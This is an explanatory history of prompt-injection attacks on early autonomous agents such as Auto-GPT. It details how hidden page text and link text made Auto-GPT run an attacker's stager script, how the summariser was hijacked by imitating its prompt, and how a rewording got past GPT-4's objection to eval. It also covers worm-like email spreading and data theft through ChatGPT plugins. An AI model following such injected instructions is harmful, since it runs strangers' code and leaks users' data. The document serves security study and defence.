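# Prompt injection against Auto-GPT and other early autonomous agents

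## What early autonomous agents were and how they read the web

Auto-GPT is an open-source program from March 2023 that gives a large language model a goal and lets the model choose commands to run on the user's computer. Programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and carry it out are called agents. A language model on its own only produces text, but Auto-GPT could use that text to search the web, save a file or run a program.

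Auto-GPT also read web pages, and anyone can write a web page. A stranger could therefore leave instructions on a page in the hope that the model would follow them once the agent fetched it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it worked against Auto-GPT. *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (June 2023), by the security firm Positive Security, describes a demonstration in which a page made the agent run code of the attacker's choosing. On some installations, that code could then take over the machine.

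### Three programs from one spring

Toran Bruce Richards uploaded Auto-GPT to GitHub on 30 March 2023. Richards ran Significant Gravitas, an Edinburgh company that set out to use video-game techniques in other fields, as Kahn reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023). Auto-GPT usually ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released weeks earlier.

Yohei Nakajima, a venture investor in Seattle who was new to GitHub, built BabyAGI. He had noticed people asking ChatGPT to act as the co-founder of a startup and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. He posted a prototype on Twitter on 28 March, two days before Auto-GPT appeared. A friend came up with the name, which Nakajima did not mean literally (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The version he put on GitHub had about a hundred lines of code, and Kahn thought this simplicity was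 part of its appeal.

A small team called Reworkd followed with AgentGPT in April. The tool's first release notes, copied in NewReleases' *reworkd/AgentGPT v.0.1.0-beta*, describe it as an attempt at "AutoGPT directly in the browser", so people could try an agent without installing anything.

Within weeks, Auto-GPT had more GitHub stars than the Python language or PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, according to Chen's essay *Exploring Autonomous Agents* on the website of the investment firm Sequoia. By April 2024 the software index Ecosyste.ms counted 161,310 stars for Auto-GPT. A member of the Reworkd team claimed on Product Hunt that AgentGPT had gained a million users and 30,000 stars within a few months. Starring a project takes one click, so star counts measure curiosity better than use. The number of contributors is a firmer sign of activity, and Positive Security counted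 more than 300 people who had worked on Auto-GPT by the end of June 2023.

Kahn found some people using BabyAGI to look for sales prospects, others using Auto-GPT to research products or prepare for podcasts, and several using some version of these agents to write, test and debug software. One user gave an agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, and it reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted hostile tweets.

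Early testers reported that the agents performed poorly. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware who tried both Auto-GPT and BabyAGI that April could not find "a single practical use case where they do a good job". Two months later, Positive Security found that Auto-GPT easily got stuck on rather simple tasks, fell into infinite loops or lost track of the goal entirely. In the README for *Auto-GPT*, Significant Gravitas called the program "just an experiment" and asked anyone who got it to perform well in a complex business setting to share the results. These accounts are impressions from use and include no count of failed runs, so it is hard to say how often an ordinary user's agent got stuck.

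Getting stuck cost money, because every turn was another paid request to OpenAI. GPT-4 then cost about $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens, where a thousand tokens is roughly 750 words. A turn that sent 4,000 tokens and got 500 back would cost 15 cents, so an agent stuck in a loop for a hundred such turns would cost $15 without making any progress.

### One turn of the loop

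Suppose a user asks Auto-GPT to summarise a web page and save the summary. The program first expands this request into a description of a role and a set of goals for the model. It then adds a list of the available commands and the format in which the model must answer, and sends all of this to the model as a prompt.

The required format is JSON, a way of writing labelled fields that ordinary software can read. The model uses some fields to write out its reasoning, a plan and criticism of that plan in natural language. Another part names exactly one command and its arguments. For the user's request, the command would probably be `browse_website`, with the page's address and a question about what to look for.

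Auto-GPT reads the reply, shows the reasoning to the user and picks out the command. By default it waits for the user's approval before running the command, though continuous mode removes that step. For `browse_website`, it loads the page and makes a separate request to the model for a summary relevant to the question. It attaches the page's first five links, with their addresses and exact wording.

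The program appends the result to the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next answer. The context already holds the user's goals and the model's earlier reasoning. Auto-GPT sends the whole of it back and asks for the next command, which in this case might be `write_to_file` with the summary as its content. After that the model can choose `task_complete`, and the program stops. (The cycle resembles the ReAct loop, in which a model writes a thought and an action and then receives the result as an observation.)

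Two features of this arrangement matter for security. The model chooses each command from whatever its context contains at that moment, so the three-step plan it announced at the start does not constrain its later commands. Text from a web page also reaches the model twice, first in the request for a summary and then, in shortened form, in the context from which the model picks its next command.

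An agent could also end up on pages the user had never mentioned. Positive Security observed that Auto-GPT tended to run a search whenever it needed more information or hit an error, even in tasks that should not have needed the internet. The search command was named `google` but sent its queries to DuckDuckGo by default. Each result included a short description, which a stranger could also have written.

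### What the commands allowed

Version 0.4.2, from 19 June 2023, offered the model twenty commands by default.

| What the commands do | Commands |
|---|---|
| Bring in text from the web | `google`, `browse_website`, `get_hyperlinks`, `get_text_summary` |
| Change files | `write_to_file`, `append_to_file`, `replace_in_file`, `delete_file` |
| Run code | `execute_python_code`, `execute_python_file` |
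| Read the agent's own files | `read_file`, `list_files` |
| Work on a piece of code as text | `analyze_code`, `improve_code`, `write_tests` |
| Manage further agents | `start_agent`, `message_agent`, `list_agents`, `delete_agent` |
| End the session | `task_complete` |

The types of command overlap a little. `execute_python_code` saves a script before running it, so it also changes files. `read_file` can be risky because the file may hold text that the agent saved from the web ten turns earlier. Users could also enable commands that were off by default, including direct access to the system's command line, and install plugins that fed the agent incoming email.

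In their survey of agent security, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something. They argue that flexibility generally comes at the expense of security, and they grade agents on scales that include where their input comes from, who decides the sequence of steps and what actions are possible. Auto-GPT is at the most flexible end of these three scales because it read arbitrary pages, let the model decide the steps and could run programs.

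An injected instruction can do no more than the agent's commands allow, and the other two agents' commands differed considerably from Auto-GPT's. AgentGPT's first beta could not browse the web, though its developers were working on it. Version 0.3.0 added a preview of Google search with summarised results, according to Reworkd's *Releases*, but the roadmap in Reworkd's documentation still listed visiting and parsing whole websites as future work. A later version gained a tool that wrote code, but the release notes list no tool that ran it. A hostile search result could have distorted AgentGPT's answers or led it to pursue the wrong tasks, but nothing in those notes suggests that it could have started a program on the user's machine.

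The original BabyAGI could do even less. It kept a list of tasks, asked the model to complete the first one, then asked for new tasks based on the answer and reordered the list. The model "completed" a task only by writing text about it. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a documentation page for a version in the LangChain programming library, gives an example in which the objective was a weather report for San Francisco. When the task was to check the temperature, the model wrote that it would do so. For the next task it gave a UV index of 5, although it had no way to look one up.

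The same page then adds a search tool, and the answers start to include forecasts from the web. The search results also bring in untrusted text, which someone other than the user or developer could have written. The only other tool in that example writes to-do lists, so an attacker's instructions could have done little. But other developers soon built versions of BabyAGI that acted on the internet, and what an injection could achieve against them depended on the tools each developer had connected.

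### Prompt injection and the comparison with SQL

Two weeks after Auto-GPT's release, Kahn described the dangers of the new agents. They could run up large bills, users could turn them to fraud or cyberattacks, and a carelessly worded request might lead one to buy something nobody wanted. These problems start with the user or the model's mistakes, while prompt injection involves a third party.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. In the direct form, the text arrives through the agent's ordinary input, for instance in a passage the user pasted from elsewhere into a request. In the indirect form, the attacker puts it in material the model will fetch, such as a web page or a document. The user may have done no more than ask for a summary of that page. For the indirect form, Kim and colleagues assume an attacker who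 has no contact with the agent and can only alter things it may later retrieve. They call this "the most constrained yet highly realistic scenario".

The name "prompt injection" echoes SQL injection, a much older attack on databases (SQL is a language for sending commands to a database). Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name, and it builds each command by pasting the visitor's entry between two quotation marks without checking it. The database takes the first quotation mark as the start of the name and the next one as its end. A visitor who types a quotation mark can therefore end the name early, and the database reads the rest of the entry as part of the command. The visitor might use this to get a list of every customer, or to delete the list.

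Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank where the name belongs, and the database determines the command's structure from that alone. The program sends the name separately, and the database uses it only to fill the blank. If someone enters SQL commands as a name, the database looks for a customer whose name is that text and finds none.

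A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's goal and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and it computes the next token from the whole sequence. It has no equivalent of the blank in a database query to separate commands from data beforehand. A developer can put markers around the page and add a warning that everything between them is data, but these are also text in the sequence, and an attacker's text can outweigh them. Training can teach a model to give the developer's words more weight, which makes an injection less likely to succeed but doesn't provide the kind of guarantee a database does. Positive Security likewise concluded that the way people interact with the models of 2023 "does not allow for a clean separation of data and instructions".

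The comparison with databases tends to hide a further difficulty with agents. Auto-GPT needs the output of one command to shape the choice of the next, whereas no shop wants a customer's name to decide which command its database runs. A user who asks Auto-GPT to install some software may well want it to find the installation guide and follow it. A rule that the agent must never act on anything it reads would stop the attack, but it would also stop most of the useful work.

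### Containers, mounts and hosts

If an attacker gets an agent to run code, the damage depends on what that code can reach. Many users ran Auto-GPT with Docker, a program that creates containers. A container is an isolated environment in which a program can access only the files and resources it has been given. A script inside the container can delete every file it can access without touching the photographs or passwords on the host, the computer that runs the container. The user can then throw the container away and start a new one.

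Complete isolation would be inconvenient, because the user needs access to the reports that the agent writes inside a container. Docker therefore lets the user mount a folder, which makes a folder on the host visible inside the container. Programs in the container can read the files in a read-only mount but not change them, while changes they make in a writable mount also appear on the host. A writable mount is riskier if the folder holds settings or program code, which the host will load the next time the user starts the software, than if it holds only finished reports. A container also has network access unless someone configures it otherwise, and an agent that browses the web needs that access.

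Some users ran all of Auto-GPT inside a container. Others ran it directly on the host, where it was supposed to start a separate, clean container for the Python scripts that the model wrote. That container was meant to have access to the agent's working folder but not to the user's OpenAI key.

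## The test agents and warnings of early 2023

Researchers were attacking small tool-using agents before Auto-GPT existed. In *More than you've asked for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) connected a language model to mock tools and put hostile instructions in the material the tools returned, an attack they named "indirect prompt injection". The paper's first version appeared in February 2023, and a revision followed in May with a stronger model and tests on Microsoft's Bing Chat. Auto-GPT came out between the two versions, but the revision left autonomous agents to future work.

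### The mock applications

For the February version, the researchers used the LangChain library to build a chat assistant on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4. The assistant could search the web, look at the page the user had open, fetch a web address, read an address book and send email. For one test they added a simple memory that let the model store notes under a label. The assistant ran a ReAct loop, and its prompt described each tool. The May version gave much the same tools to GPT-4, which used them well without the ReAct format.

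The tools were all simulated. When the model requested a web page, the application returned text that the researchers had prepared, and it did not send the model's emails. Most of the tests also used a harmless instruction to talk like a pirate, which made success easy to see. But a model might follow a harmless instruction and refuse a damaging one, so a pirate answer is weaker evidence of danger than a stolen file would have been.

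The GPT-4 application probably made the attack easier by passing the tools' results to the model as system messages, which OpenAI's chat format provides for the developer's instructions. The hostile text was therefore labeled as if it came from the developer. The developer's real instructions included a short warning to avoid prompt injections, but GPT-4 followed the hostile text anyway.

After each request, the LangChain assistant kept only the model's final answer in the chat history and dropped the tool results, including any injected text. This hindered the attack, so the researchers made the model copy the injected instructions into its answer. An attacker would have had less trouble with Auto-GPT, which added each command's output to the context for the next turn.

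### Fetching, remembering and spreading

In one of the February tests, a user asked when Albert Einstein was born, and the search tool returned a Wikipedia article with a hidden comment in the middle. The comment told the model to ignore the question and search for a meaningless keyword. That search returned the attacker's main instructions, and the assistant then gave Einstein's correct birth date in a pirate accent. The comment took up 34 of the 1,865 tokens in the context, or 1.8%. An attacker may therefore need only a sentence or two on a page people trust, and can put the rest where no human reader will look. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable* (2025) describes a similar attack on commercial web agents, in which a Reddit post sends the agent to a malicious site that holds the main instructions.

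The remote-control test started with an assistant that had already accepted an injected instruction to check a certain web address for updates before every request. The instruction resembled a notice about a new software feature. When the user asked for a summary of a page about birds, GPT-4 fetched the address, received a new instruction, then opened the page and summarised it in the voice of a pirate. Whoever controlled the address could have changed the instruction at any time. They could also have received private information, because an agent can include it in the address it requests.

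Because the researchers supplied the fetched text themselves, the test showed only that GPT-4 would keep requesting new instructions. In October 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger carried out a similar attack on a real agent, Claude Computer Use, a demo in which Anthropic's model operates a desktop computer. The developer Simon Willison reported that Rehberger used a web page to make the agent download and launch a program that connected the computer to a control server.

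The memory test ran over two sessions. In the first, injected text made GPT-4 save a note about "the last conversation", which contained the pirate instruction and a remark that the conversation had been about birds. The researchers then reset the assistant. When the user asked it to recall the last conversation, it read the note and went back to talking like a pirate. An agent that reads its notes unprompted would not need the user's request. Auto-GPT's saved files could carry an injection between sessions in the same way. Later work, including *Context manipulation attacks* (2025), also found web agents susceptible to corrupted memory.

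The email test resembled a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. A user asked GPT-4 to check for new email. The waiting message claimed that the user had configured the assistant to obey its sender, and it asked the assistant to send the same message to every contact. GPT-4 looked up the three contacts and emailed all of them, including the user and the original sender. It then told the user what it had done, so the attack was not hidden.

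The published exchange ends before any second assistant reads the message. In the February run, the outgoing email contained an unfilled placeholder where the next copy of the text belonged. The test therefore covers one of the steps that a worm would need. The survey *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) describes a less conspicuous way for an injection to spread, in which one agent reads a malicious page and other agents then rely on its summary or take on tasks from it.

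The researchers reported no success rates for these tests. They printed exchanges in which the attack worked, and argued that rates are hard to measure in a conversation that changes with each message. Their remarks on difficulty differ greatly between the two versions. In February, text-davinci-003 often lost track of the injected instructions. It struggled to keep fetching new ones from one user message to the next, and in a test meant to extract the user's real name, it often failed to ask for the name or to pass it on.

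By May, the researchers had reported that their injected prompts often worked on the first attempt. They left their spelling mistakes in to show how little skill an attacker needed. In February they had expected better models to follow injected instructions more persistently. The results with GPT-4 fit that expectation, though the application had changed as well as the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that two later benchmarks measured success rates above 60% across leading models with several tools.

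For the May revision, the researchers also tested a real product, Bing Chat. It could read whatever page the user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser, so they could test it by opening local files with hidden instructions, without publishing anything another user might load. The instructions got Bing Chat to ask for the user's name and offer a link that would send it to the attacker. In another test, Bing Chat denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. It could search and talk but could not run a program on the user's computer, so these attacks had to work by misleading the user.

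A smaller test targeted GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as a programmer typed. A comment in one open file changed Copilot's suggestion in another, but the effect weakened considerably in larger projects. Copilot can now also run commands, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes a vulnerability in which text in project files led Copilot to run an attacker's commands.

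### How far reading resembles running code

Greshake and colleagues compared a model that processes untrusted text from the web to a computer that executes arbitrary code. Malware on such a computer often starts with a small loader that downloads the main program. It may then save itself to survive a restart and contact a server for orders. The researchers imitated each of these steps with English sentences.

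Unlike a processor, a model may not carry out each instruction exactly. text-davinci-003 abandoned instructions halfway, and Positive Security later found that GPT-4 tended to ignore a script that a page told it to run and write its own instead. This gives users only limited protection, because an attacker can leave the same text on many pages and wait for one agent to follow it.

The word "arbitrary" is also too strong for the test applications. Arbitrary code execution lets an attacker run any program, whereas text injected into the February assistant could only trigger a handful of tools. It could make the assistant send an email but not delete a file. But when an agent can write and run scripts, the model can turn an injected instruction into whatever program the attacker wants. Auto-GPT had commands for writing and running scripts, so the comparison is nearly literal in its case.

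Injected text is in one way harder to deal with than code. A browser can block a page's scripts and still show the article because scripts have a recognisable form, but an injected instruction is ordinary prose, like the rest of the article. An injected instruction can also be unreadable to a human. The researchers wrote one in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and Bing Chat decoded and followed it after a one-line request to do so.

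### Warnings that named Auto-GPT

Willison (2023) published *Prompt injection* on 14 April, two weeks after Auto-GPT's release. It lists Auto-GPT among the systems that let a model make requests, run searches or execute code. Willison wrote that such tools turn prompt injection "from a curiosity to a genuinely dangerous vulnerability". If someone tricks a translation program into talking like a pirate, only that person sees the result. But if an assistant can read and send email, a stranger's message might make it forward the user's most interesting emails and then delete the evidence.

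The email attack was a thought experiment about another developer's prototype, and Willison did not test Auto-GPT. In the tests he did run, he got GPT-3 to answer in pirate English when the developer's prompt asked for French. After some experimenting, he got the same result from GPT-4, even though it received the developer's instructions in a separate system message.

Willison also tested his own plugin, which let ChatGPT query a database. He typed an instruction that led ChatGPT to look up a list of users and put the results in a web link. Clicking the link would have sent the list to the site's owner. The version in which the instruction arrives by email was again hypothetical. The post's clearest evidence of indirect injection on a live system came from the researcher Mark Riedl, who had added a line of white text on a white background to his academic profile. Bing then described him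 as a time travel expert.

The following week, VentureBeat called the post a "disturbing demonstration" and credited Willison with an injection "guaranteed to work 100% of the time". Willison had used those words to say that he had yet to see a defence with such a guarantee. VentureBeat also described attackers linking GPT-4 to agents like Auto-GPT, but in Willison's account the user connects the model to the tools and the attacker only supplies text. The Decoder, a technology news site, more accurately reported the post as a warning.

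VentureBeat described a scenario from Dan Shiebler, head of machine learning at Abnormal Security. Shiebler imagined a private-investigation firm that connects Auto-GPT to its internal systems and asks it to log everything it can find about a certain person. That person knows about the agent and sets up a web page with instructions to look in the firm's database and email the contents to an outside address. According to VentureBeat, the attacker would only need to host the page where Auto-GPT would find it. But the attack would also need the model to follow the page's instructions, the agent to have a way to send the data out and, outside continuous mode, a user to approve the commands.

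Shiebler thought the risk was probably serious enough to keep many companies from using such agents. Bob Ippolito, a technology entrepreneur, expected attackers to plant text that would make Auto-GPT leak personal information or passwords for online services. Steve Grobman, McAfee's chief technology officer, compared the problem to SQL injection and wanted developers to assume attackers would try prompt injection. These were informed predictions, and none described a test.

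Joseph Thacker, a security engineer at AppOmni, was calmer than the others. He told VentureBeat that the attacks were worth talking about and that there would definitely be vulnerabilities, but he did not expect "the end of the world". In a blog post the next month, he described how advertisers could put injected text in ads on millions of pages, where people's private assistants would eventually encounter it. He advised developers not to combine web search with tools that had sensitive access until better protection existed. Auto-GPT combined web browsing with running code by default, so users who followed this advice would have had to give up one of them.

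Prompt injection has remained a serious problem. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of common software risks, named it the top risk for agent applications in its 2026 ranking.

### A second model as a filter

People who heard about these attacks often suggested having another model read each page first and block anything that looked like an injection. But the second model has to read the hostile text too, so an attacker can add a passage that makes it report the page as harmless. A third model would have the same weakness. Willison had already made this objection in a September 2022 post titled "You can't solve AI security problems with more AI".

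Greshake and colleagues described a related dilemma. A filter model that had not been trained to follow instructions would be harder to hijack, but it would probably be less capable and might miss an encoded message that the main model could decode. They also considered a supervisor model that looks for signs of an attack without reading the retrieved text. It might catch some scams, but it would struggle to recognise a false summary without checking the source, and checking the source would expose it to the injection.

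A filter can still be worth having, because text that fools two models is harder to write than text that fools one. Willison accepted that plenty of filters were 95% effective, but argued that attackers would find the remaining 5%. If a filter has a 95% chance of stopping each new wording, independently of the others, an attacker who tries twenty wordings has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. With an open-source agent, the attacker can test the wordings on their own computer and publish only one that works.

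More recent safeguards have not removed the problem. In 2026 Willison reported that Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode, the default protection in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Rehberger said the attack worked 80% of the time.

In the April post, Willison recommended showing users the full text of the model's prompt and asking for their approval before any risky action. He did not think either measure was enough, since an attacker could still trick a user into clicking a link that leaked data. Eleven days later he proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models with different access. Running an agent in a container can limit the damage from a hijacking but does not prevent it.

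### The nearest tests on real tools

No one appears to have published an injection test on Auto-GPT, BabyAGI or AgentGPT before Positive Security on 29 June 2023. The closest earlier test was Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT plugins that May. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison (2023) called it the first working example he had seen of prompt injection extracting private data. ChatGPT used the WebPilot plugin to open a page with injected text, which made it fetch the user's latest email from Gmail through the Zapier plugin. ChatGPT then summarised the email, encoded the summary and sent it out by using WebPilot to open a web address that contained it.

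Rehberger did not release the injected text. *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes an earlier, milder version in which a page made ChatGPT search for a flight. He considered that mostly a waste of time and tokens, so he looked for a plugin that could act on the user's behalf.

A Tom's Hardware journalist reproduced the flight version in *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*. He copied one of the site's articles, added a request for flights from Seattle to Hawaii at the end and asked ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT summarised the article correctly, then started the Expedia plugin without asking and recommended three flights, but did not book any.

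These tests involved a real product, and Rehberger's reached a real mailbox, which the mock applications could not do. But the plugins gave ChatGPT access only to online services, so the attacks never reached the user's own computer.

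## How a web page made Auto-GPT run code

A month after Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT plugins, Positive Security used a web page to start a program on the system running Auto-GPT, when the user had asked only for a summary of a website. The team began work on 7 June 2023, reported the problem to Auto-GPT's developers a week later, and published its account with a video of the attack two weeks after that.

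### The conditions

Most of the account is about version 0.4.0, running in Docker with its default settings. The video must show a slightly later version, because it uses a command introduced in version 0.4.1 on 19 June. The researchers listed all versions as affected.

The researchers used GPT-4, which may not have been Auto-GPT's default model at the time. According to the release notes for Auto-GPT v0.4.4, the main model "defaults to GPT-4 once again", so some earlier versions apparently defaulted to another model, probably GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers gave no separate results for a weaker model, which might have resisted the attack less but might also have made more mistakes in following the attacker's instructions.

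In the demonstration, the attacker controlled the whole page. The researchers set the hostile instructions in a font of size zero and filled the visible part of the page with unrelated content from elsewhere, so a human visitor would have noticed nothing. They described this as added flavour. The attack would also have worked with the instructions in plain view, because Auto-GPT extracted the page's text whatever its size.

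In the demonstration, the user sent the agent to the page. Otherwise, an attacker would have had to wait for the agent to find it through a search. The researchers checked whether Auto-GPT's search results included advertisements, because an attacker could then have paid to appear under common search terms, but they found none in their tests.

Finally, the user had to authorise the commands. In the video, the researchers play a naive user who approves several steps in advance, trusting the agent to follow the three-step plan it has just displayed. A user running Auto-GPT in continuous mode would have given that permission for the whole session.

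### From the request to the attacker's program

The run in the video goes roughly as follows.

1. The user asks for a summary of the website, and GPT-4 chooses `browse_website`.
2. Auto-GPT returns a summary of the page with its first five links. The wording of one link is an instruction to use a particular command, together with a very short Python script.
3. With this in its context, GPT-4 chooses `execute_python_code` and copies the script into the command's argument.
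4. Auto-GPT saves the script as a file and runs it. The script downloads a second, longer script from the attacker's server and runs that too.

Malware developers call the short script a stager. It suited the attack well because GPT-4 had to reproduce only a line or so of code correctly. The second script never passed through the model, so the model could not garble or refuse it, and it could be any length. Once the second script started, the attacker no longer needed GPT-4, but the code was still inside the container, and reaching the host required another weakness.

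In version 0.4.0, GPT-4 needed two turns for the third step, one to save the script with `write_to_file` and another to run it with `execute_python_file`. Version 0.4.1 combined the two in a single command. According to the release notes, copied in NewReleases' *Auto-GPT v0.4.1*, the agent should now "choke less" on Python code, could create and run it inside Docker, and should select commands more dependably. These were sensible improvements for an agent that kept getting stuck, but the greater reliability would also have helped an attacker.

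The researchers looked at other commands before settling on these. Two of the file commands could in principle have overwritten part of Auto-GPT itself, but the default settings confined them to the agent's working folder. The commands for using the command line and downloading files would have been useful to an attacker, but both were off by default.

### A summary stood in the way

For a while the attack worked badly, and the researchers did not see why. They could easily get GPT-4 to attempt what they wanted, but it kept getting the details wrong. Eventually they realised that the model choosing the commands received only the summary of their page that `browse_website` returned, not the page itself.

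An earlier version of Auto-GPT split a web page into pieces of up to 8,192 characters, had the model summarise each piece, and then had it combine those summaries into one. This kept long pages within the model's limits, since the standard GPT-4 accepted only about 8,000 tokens in total. There is no sign that anyone intended it as a security measure.

Summarizing the page still got in the attacker's way, because a summary can keep the gist of an instruction ("the site asks visitors to run a script") and lose the script itself. Code has to arrive exactly as written, since one wrong character in a web address is enough to stop the download. GPT-4 then replaced the missing code with its own, which did something reasonable but useless to the attacker.

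The researchers found two ways around this. The simpler one used the links whose text Auto-GPT attached unchanged to the summary. A link's text can be anything, so an instruction written as a link reached the main loop intact if it was among the first five links on the page.

The other way was to use prompt injection on the summarising step as well. Auto-GPT is open-source, so the researchers knew the exact wording of its request for a summary. They wrote a page that looked like a record of that request being made and answered several times, with exactly the same text as the "summary" each time. Two of the fake requests also included a statement that the task had changed from summarising to repeating. The page ended with one more request and no answer.

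When Auto-GPT placed this page inside its real request, the model supplied the missing answer and returned the string. A language model continues the text it receives, and several identical exchanges make another one very likely. The researchers noted that models of the time tended to get stuck in loops when their prompt was repetitive, and they deliberately exploited this. The returned string could then carry a second injection, aimed at Auto-GPT's main loop. They called the method "quite reliable" but gave no figure.

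It is not certain which model the nested injection worked on. By version 0.4.4, Auto-GPT's developers had assigned summaries to the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo and the choice of commands to GPT-4. If the attacked version divided the work similarly, the injection first worked on GPT-3.5-turbo, and GPT-4 then received the attacker's exact words from another part of Auto-GPT.

The two routes would need different fixes. Developers could have closed the first by leaving out the text of links, though this would have made the agent somewhat worse at browsing. Rewording the request for a summary would have made the imitation in the second route fail, but only until an attacker looked up the new wording. A summary is also a poor barrier in principle, because a model writes it after reading the hostile text. Willison had pointed out the same weakness in filters.

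### What GPT-4 did with the instructions

The researchers first assumed GPT-4 would need a reason to run a stranger's script. In one attempt, they wrote on the page that its contents were encoded and that a script would decode them. GPT-4 tended to ignore the script and write its own, which fetched the page and tried to decode it from Base64. In another attempt, they wrote that the page was inaccessible without a certain script. GPT-4 then wrote a thoroughly commented program that showed the basic use of a standard Python library for fetching web pages.

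Positive Security concluded that the stories were a distraction. That is plausible, since each story gave the model a problem to solve, and GPT-4 already knew the usual solution. But the researchers tried the stories before they had noticed the summary, so some of the scripts that GPT-4 "ignored" may never have reached it. They reported that plain instructions were completely sufficient once they had got around the summary, and did not report retesting the stories under the same conditions. Their account is therefore good evidence that an attacker didn't need a story, but weaker evidence that a story made the attack less likely to work.

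Naming one of Auto-GPT's commands in the instruction and specifying what to do with it helped. The names were in the public code and matched the list that Auto-GPT gave the model. A vague request to run some code leaves the model to work out how, which gives it another chance to improvise.

When the page told GPT-4 to write a file and then run it, the model often skipped the first step and tried to run a file that did not exist yet. The researchers got better results when the page told it only to write the file. Once GPT-4 had saved a Python file, it very reliably chose to run it next, with the correct filename, although nothing in the context had mentioned running it.

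In version 0.4.0, a successful page needed only to contain an instruction to save a file, a routine action for Auto-GPT. The model itself added the dangerous step of running the file, because that usually follows saving a program. A filter that looked for requests to run code would have found none, although it might have detected that the file contained a program.

### The function GPT-4 distrusted

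The first versions of the stager downloaded the second script and passed it to `eval`, a Python function that executes text as code. GPT-4 generated warnings about running untrusted code from the internet, and it sometimes changed the stager in ways that would have stopped the attack. It either made the stager print the second script without executing it or replaced `eval` with `literal_eval`, which accepts only plain data such as numbers and lists.

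The researchers then rewrote the stager to start a separate download program and pass the result straight to the Python interpreter. This version still ran unseen code from the attacker's server, but GPT-4 never objected to it. The researchers inferred that GPT-4 had objected earlier because its training data contained many warnings about `eval`, rather than because it had a deeper understanding of its situation.

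Several details support them. Programming guides recommend `literal_eval` as the standard replacement for `eval`, and GPT-4 suggested it even where it could not have done what the script was meant to do. GPT-4 also objected to how the code would run, but apparently not to the stranger fact that a web page the user wanted summarised contained instructions for it to follow. A person who understood the situation would have stopped at those instructions without considering which function to use.

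But this comparison isn't enough to establish the conclusion. GPT-4 objected only some of the time, and the researchers did not say how often or how many runs they made with the second version. Programmers also warn each other against piping a download straight into an interpreter, so the training data presumably contained objections to the replacement too, though perhaps fewer or in a less similar form. And GPT-4 chose to print the script first, as a careful person would with unfamiliar code. The model may have had some notion of the danger that only certain wordings triggered. Separating these explanations would require keeping the script's effect constant, varying the function and the phrasing, and counting refusals over many runs.

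For a user of Auto-GPT the difference hardly mattered. Whatever lay behind the objection, one rewrite got past it.

### Over 90%, of an unknown number

The researchers spent about a day improving the injected text, mostly to get GPT-4 to follow it without errors, and reported a success rate above 90% for the final version. They did not publish the number of trials. If they had seen 19 successes in 20 runs, for example, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%.

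They also did not define success in detail. The figure presumably covers runs in which the agent had already opened the page and someone approved the commands, so it doesn't measure how likely an attack was in ordinary use. One team wrote the text, refined it against one agent and then tested it on that same agent. It is also unclear whether the figure is for the two-command attack on version 0.4.0 or the simpler one in the video.

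The nearest measurement over a wider range of attacks is lower. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4 in a ReAct loop was vulnerable between 24% and 47% of the time on InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark. Benchmarks use attacks written in advance for many situations, while Positive Security could keep adjusting one attack until it worked. Positive Security's higher figure is arguably more relevant to someone deciding whether to run Auto-GPT, because a real attacker can adjust too. A day's work is also little effort for a page that could keep affecting every agent that opened it.

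### Diverted agents that failed the attacker

The researchers found it "trivially easy" to get GPT-4 to attempt what they wanted, but quite hard to get it to do exactly what they intended. Two years later, *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured the same difference in agents that operate websites for a user. The benchmark recorded separately whether an injection diverted the agent and whether the attacker achieved their goal.

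The team, most of them at Meta, ran private copies of a site resembling GitLab, where programmers share code, and one resembling Reddit. The attacker had much less power than the owner of Positive Security's page, and could open an issue or post a comment like any other member but not change the layout or other people's posts. The user asked for something simple, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue, while the attacker tried to make the agent do something harmful, such as deleting the user's project, adding the attacker as an owner or changing the email address on the user's account.

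The team paired each of the 21 attacker goals with two user requests and two styles of injection, which made 84 tests. A program inspected the site afterwards to check whether the attacker had succeeded, for example whether the project was gone. The team used GPT-4o to judge from the agent's reasoning and actions whether it had been diverted at all. This second measure is less objective because it relies on one model's interpretation of another model's behaviour.

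The main results, all with some defence against injection switched on, were these:

| Model behind the agent | Diverted from the user's task | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 51% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 50% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 1% |

With o1, the agent was diverted in 72 tests, but attackers succeeded in 14. Across all configurations, agents were diverted in 16–86% of tests and attackers succeeded in 0–17%.

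Evtimov and colleagues went through GPT-4o's actions by hand to see where the attacks failed. In nearly half of the cases they examined, the agent's first action after encountering the injection served the attacker. Some agents then returned to the user's request, while others kept trying to help the attacker but clicked on the wrong things. The team called this effect "security through incompetence". Agents also did poorly on ordinary tasks on the same two sites without an attack, where o1 completed 21% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only 2%.

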